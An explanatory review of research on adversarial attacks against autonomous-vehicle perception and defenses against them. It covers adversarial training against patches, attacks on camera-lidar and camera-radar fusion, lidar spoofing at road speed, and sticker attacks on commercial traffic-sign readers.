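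Curvature regularization adds a penalty for curvature to the ordinary training loss. Curvature can be estimated by comparing the slope at an image with the slope a short step away, which takes less computation than searching for the worst perturbation. Modas and colleagues report that this method gave results comparable to adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and was much faster. This is good evidence that curvature matters for robustness, but the method has not replaced adversarial training, which Bunzel describes as the most widely studied and tested family of defenses.

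Vehicles also need robust detectors. Detectors are trained with one loss for location and another for the label, and an attack on either can damage both. The survey describes a method that uses both losses to create the altered training images. The method improved adversarial accuracy by 20% to 30%, though the survey doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. The survey's measure of detection accuracy is the share of real objects found, which doesn't account for false detections.

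### Does adversarial training work against stickers?

All these results are for on-signal attacks. Modas and colleagues write that researchers had not yet studied adversarial training for physical perturbations, and that adapting it is "straightforward". The first claim was out of date. Nine months before the survey appeared, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, had tested adversarial training against the stop sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. They were clearly studying it as a defense against physical attacks, although the attack they tested was arguably not truly physical, because they added the stickers to images digitally.

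Ordinary adversarial training did poorly against sticker attacks. Even the best version classified fewer than 50% of stop signs correctly under the stronger ones. The same kind of training worked much better against small changes spread over the whole image, which suggests that the networks had learned to resist those changes rather than stickers.

The two attacks distribute their changes differently. Changing every pixel of a 32-by-32 image by 8 adds up to 8,192 in each color. Changing every pixel in a 7-by-7 patch by 127 adds up to only 6,223, but each of those pixels changes by about 16 times the limit used in training. Adversarial training prepares a network for the perturbations in S, which do not include this patch. More generally, according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, training against one type of perturbation may not protect against another.

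Wu and colleagues then put patches into S. For each training image, a program moved a gray rectangle to find where it did the most harm, then optimized the pattern inside it. The resulting network classified more than 90% of the attacked stop signs correctly, and all of the unaltered ones. Its accuracy across all types of sign was about 95%, compared with 98.7% for the original network. The test used only 40 stop signs, but the difference between under 50% and over 90% is too large to attribute to chance.

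The formula is easy to adapt because only S changes, but searching the possible patch positions is harder. A 7-by-7 patch has 676 possible positions in a 32-by-32 image, and the program has to test them for every training image. A shortcut that tested only the ten most promising positions reduced accuracy under attack to about 85%. A vehicle's camera produces far larger images. Training for physical attacks should also cover changes in viewpoint and lighting, which Wu and colleagues left out.

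Adversarial training also helps less on harder images. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) tested it against the same kind of rectangle. Accuracy under attack was about 87% on CIFAR-10 but 60% on TinyImageNet, which has more categories. The trained networks scored 76 on CIFAR-10 and 64 on TinyImageNet at telling familiar categories from unfamiliar ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. That is a weakness for driving, where cameras will capture objects that were not in the network's training data.

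Frossard and colleagues also write that adversarial training can provide robustness against "any" type of perturbation, for any sensor whose data go through a machine learning model. This is true of the formula, but in practice someone has to describe the attacks well enough for a program to search through them, and the protection may not extend to other attacks. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for robust design in general, which aims for acceptable performance across conditions that the designer defines in advance.

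### Why do these perturbations exist?

Modas and colleagues expect the vulnerability to come from a combination of the data, the network's design and the way it learns. Larger networks seem to gain more from adversarial training, but according to the survey, researchers don't yet know how other design choices, such as filter size, affect robustness, or how all these causes interact. Modas and colleagues call for models whose reasoning people can interpret, partly because understanding how a network works might reveal why it fails.

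*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* treats adversarial examples as a tool for studying neural networks. An attack finds the point nearest to an image where a network changes its decision, so many attacks can map the decision boundary. These maps show that the boundary's most curved directions are similar for different images, and that universal perturbations lie mostly along them. The review concludes that adversarial examples reflect how networks make decisions and are more than isolated loopholes. Several rules can fit the same training data and work on new images, and a network may learn one that relies on patterns people don't use.

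A network that resists perturbations might rely on patterns closer to the ones people use. The survey reports early but unconfirmed signs of this. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 21 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness did not guarantee that they categorized images as people do. Robust networks may still be easier to interpret in other ways, but adversarial training alone seems unlikely to produce the transparent models that the survey calls for.

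## Do the attacks endanger a real vehicle that combines several sensors?

Modas and colleagues link each of their four attack goals to a danger on the road. A vehicle could hit a pedestrian or car hidden from its sensors, stop suddenly for a false object, act wrongly after misreading a sign, or mistake its location because of counterfeit GPS signals. They conclude that attacks with objects and patches pose "a very serious threat" to autonomous vehicles.

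That conclusion rests mostly on errors in a single sensor or network. An error causes a crash only if it lasts long enough, the other sensors don't correct it, and the driving software acts on it. The authors themselves caution that researchers had tested many attacks on only a few models, often with similar designs and training data, so the attacks might fail on others. Most tests also assumed white-box or gray-box knowledge. The authors call for black-box attacks that still work when the viewing angle and lighting change, and consider simulators a promising way to test many different situations.

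The survey covers no attacks on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture of the scene. Modas and colleagues write that the effect of attacks on fused signals was "still not studied". They propose research into which sensors contribute most to wrong decisions and whether the sensors that aren't under attack can keep the vehicle's decisions correct. They also suggest studying attacks on the fusion itself.

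### How much can a second sensor help?

Suppose that an attack makes a camera miss an object 70% of the time, that the lidar misses it 10% of the time, and that these errors are independent. A vehicle that accepts a detection from either sensor misses the object only when both sensors do, or 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of the time. A vehicle that requires both sensors to agree detects the object 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the time and misses it 73% of the time, slightly more often than the camera alone.

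A vehicle that accepts either sensor's detection is less likely to miss a real object but more likely to react to a false one. If an attacker can make the lidar report a nonexistent car 75% of the time, and the camera reports one in the same place 1% of the time, this vehicle reacts to the false car about 75% of the time. A vehicle that requires both sensors to agree reacts less than 1% of the time, but an attacker can hide a real object from it by fooling only one sensor.

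An object that deceives both sensors weakens the protection further. If it raises the lidar's miss rate to 70% as well, a vehicle that accepts a detection from either sensor still misses the object 49% of the time, even if the sensors' errors are independent. If both sensors fail at the same moments, perhaps because their errors depend on the angle of approach, the miss rate rises to 70%, the same as with one sensor.

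Some real systems detect objects with each sensor separately, then combine the detections using fixed rules. Others feed data from all the sensors into a neural network, which learns in training how much to rely on each one. Researchers can't work out the effect of an attack on such a network from the sensors' separate error rates, so they have to test it.

### Objects that deceive a camera and lidar together

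In one of the early tests, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), Tu, Li and colleagues extended the work on the roof object that had hidden cars from lidar detectors. They simulated a new object on the roofs of vehicles in recorded road scenes, using about 12,000 vehicles from one dataset and 78,000 from another. A single object design could hide many different vehicles from a detector that combined camera images with lidar data.

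The camera was more vulnerable than the lidar. The attack was very weak when the researchers designed the object to corrupt only the lidar data, and much stronger when they targeted the images. The detector was also more vulnerable with camera images than with lidar alone, which shows that adding a sensor can introduce a weakness. These results partly answer the survey's question about which sensors contribute most to errors, at least for this detector.

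The object also caused false detections far from the vehicle carrying it, because the detector matched some parts of the image to the wrong places in the 3D scene. Adversarial training, combined with removing noise from the network's internal data, made vehicles much harder to hide. The distant false detections were harder to prevent because they came partly from the inaccurate matching.

These results come from simulation, which left out shadows and reflective materials. The researchers also counted a vehicle as hidden unless the detector's box and the box marking the vehicle's true position overlapped by more than 70% of the total area they covered. A slightly misplaced box therefore counted as a miss, although a real vehicle might still brake in response to it.

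Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested objects placed on the road, including a traffic cone with an altered shape. They attacked fusion software from Apollo and Autoware, using 100 recorded road scenes for each of three types of object. When the attacker had full knowledge of the software, the attack succeeded more than 91% of the time. Objects designed for one fusion system worked on another about 75% of the time. Modas and colleagues had found weaker transfer for object and patch attacks in general.

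The researchers also 3D-printed an object and recorded it with a lidar mounted on a vehicle. The lidar software missed it in 107 of 108 frames. They tested the camera and lidar together only in a miniature scene, where both failed to detect the object at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a vehicle run by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

One object changed what both sensors measured, which is strong evidence against relying on the sensors' errors being independent. The evidence that a real car would crash is weaker, because the collisions happened only in simulation and the fusion software used no radar. A separate emergency braking system might still stop the car, though Cao and colleagues cite a study in which such systems failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

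### How much have researchers tested since?

Research on attacks against sensor fusion has grown slowly. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published from 2019 to 2025. Only seven covered fusion systems, and several of those tested attacks on just one sensor. The earliest of the seven dates from 2020 and concerns GPS, so Modas and colleagues were nearly right to call the subject unstudied.

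Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests. Sixteen proposed sensor fusion as a defense, often without evidence that it would stop the attack they had demonstrated. Khan and colleagues also found that existing simulators are poorly suited to studying these attacks. Developers built the simulators to test ordinary driving, so they don't realistically model how a laser saturates a camera or how weather weakens the beam. The survey's advice to use simulators is sensible for studying how a vehicle reacts to an error, but they are less reliable for judging whether an attacker could cause the error.

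Khan and colleagues also simulated their own attack on a camera and a lidar at once. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded image and a matching group of points into the lidar scan. The software, PointPillars, detected the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. They describe PointPillars as a fusion model, but elsewhere they list it among algorithms that process lidar data. The false lidar points alone may therefore explain the detection, so the result is weak evidence about fusion.

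### Cameras combined with radar

In a broader test, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five systems that combine cameras with radar, using recorded drives. Two detect objects, and three estimate distances across the scene. The researchers applied seven kinds of blur and one lens distortion to the camera images. They altered the radar data by making distances wrong, adding false points or removing real ones. They attacked one sensor at a time and did not need to know how the systems worked internally.

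The table shows how each system's result changed from its result without an attack. For the detectors, RADIANT and CRN, the measure is mean average precision, so a decrease is worse. For the other three, it is average distance error, so an increase is worse. The blur imitates vertical camera movement.

| System | Mild camera blur | Strong camera blur | 70% of radar points removed | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
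|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | −20% | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| CRN | −14% | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | +48% | +175% | +4% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | +251% | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN | +104% | +333% | +2% | +17% |

Camera perturbations did far more damage than radar perturbations in all five systems. The 251% increase in distance error under mild blur, which Zhou and colleagues highlight, was the largest among the three systems. RC-PDA's error rose by less than half. The two detectors also started from different scores in the camera and radar tests, so the percentages are safer to compare than the scores.

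The 25% loss for the detectors probably understates the danger. Their scores leveled off at about three quarters of the original under most of the strong camera perturbations. The researchers altered only the front camera's images, while the cars that recorded the dataset carried six cameras. The scores probably leveled off because strong blur wiped out most detections ahead of the vehicle while the other cameras kept working. If so, radar did little to make up for the loss ahead, where detection matters most.

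This is partly because the systems rely mainly on camera images, since radar provides far fewer points. The detectors generally use the camera to propose objects and then discard radar points that don't match any of them. False radar points are therefore fairly harmless, but radar also can't easily reveal an object the camera has missed. In terms of the earlier example, the system nearly requires a camera detection for every object.

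The study doesn't show that radar is hard to attack, because its radar perturbations were generic. An attacker who tailored false radar points to the camera's detections might do more harm. The researchers also didn't attack both sensors at once or connect the systems to a vehicle. They suggest that fusion software should estimate how reliable each sensor is at a given moment and rely less on one that disagrees with the others, but they haven't tested such a design.

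### Lidar attacks at road speed

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested lidar attacks on a car moving at up to 60 km/h on a closed private road. Earlier tests on moving targets had reached at most 5 km/h. A person drove the car, which had a lidar on its roof, toward a pedestrian standing two meters to the side of the lane. Roadside equipment aimed laser light at the lidar from up to 110 meters away to remove the pedestrian from its scan. The researchers then checked whether detection software could still find the pedestrian.

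They tested two recent lidars, one of which uses pulse fingerprinting. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded at 60 km/h and how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Attack success, no fingerprinting | Detected without attack, no fingerprinting | Attack success, fingerprinting | Detected without attack, fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
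| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

On the lidar without fingerprinting, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 meters from the pedestrian. The researchers chose this limit because a car needs about 20 meters to brake from 60 km/h, not counting the delay before the brakes engage. A delay of half a second adds about 8 meters. If the pedestrian had been in the lane, a vehicle relying only on this lidar could not have stopped in time after detecting them at 20 meters.

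These percentages are shares of individual measurements, not of whole drives. At a typical ten scans per second, the car covers 10 meters in about six scans, so the 96% figure may come from only about two dozen scans over four drives, but the results at greater distances and other speeds support it. Driving faster did not noticeably reduce the attack's success, which removes one of the main doubts raised in the survey about attacks that use devices.

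In the fingerprinting results, the attack succeeded 50% of the time between 20 and 30 meters, but the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so the attack may have caused almost no additional failures. It clearly worked between 50 and 70 meters, where the software otherwise always detected the pedestrian.

Sato and colleagues ran a separate test, at much lower speeds, on a vehicle driven by Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable model of a car. Under attack, it failed to detect the model and drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. The researchers kept the speeds low because of the test site and the risk of damage.

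This test fills an important gap in the evidence, because a lidar attack made a real self-driving vehicle hit something. But the vehicle used an older lidar without the newer protections, and it relied on lidar data to detect obstacles in the test. The researchers think a crash at higher speed is very likely feasible, which is a reasonable inference for vehicles that depend on lidar in the same way. They accept that combining lidar with cameras and radar could reduce the danger, but they call this far from sufficient as a defense.

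The attack also leaves a distinctive random pattern in the lidar's data. Sato and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could detect this pattern and slow down. Slowing down would help even if the vehicle couldn't tell what the attack was hiding, but an attacker could still disrupt traffic this way.

### Sign readers in ordinary cars

Black-box tests on commercial products are closer to what Frossard and colleagues asked for. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the sign readers in four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose three published sign-hiding attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar networks. They made two versions of each attack, using different known detectors, and tested them on every function the cars had for reading stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They tried each of the 30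 resulting combinations three times.

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, and the rest never worked. Both worked against the stop sign function of the same car model. One used the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred poorly to a second detector outdoors. A low transfer rate in research tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular product is safe.

The attacks succeeded in 6.67% of the commercial tests, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The two figures measure different things, since the original papers mostly counted individual video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. The researchers' versions of the attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the detectors used to design them, so poor copies don't seem to explain the difference.

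Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. Three of the four car models remembered a sign they had seen for just one second, even after the researchers had hidden it for a minute. They forgot the sign only after driving past its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the car might detect the sign.

If a sticker hides a sign 90% of the time and the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign, the probability that the sticker works all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Memory makes false signs more effective, because a fake sign that deceives the car only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by the older measures fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

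Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one model that didn't remember signs also resisted every attack, and the model that failed did remember them. Differences between the companies' detection networks probably matter too, but the researchers had no access to those networks.

The cars drove at only 8 km/h, the speed limit at the test site, so their cameras had more time to detect each sign than at normal speed. Hiding attacks might therefore work better on the road. The tests also measured only what the car displayed to its driver. A successful attack removed a reminder to stop, but the driver could still see the sign.
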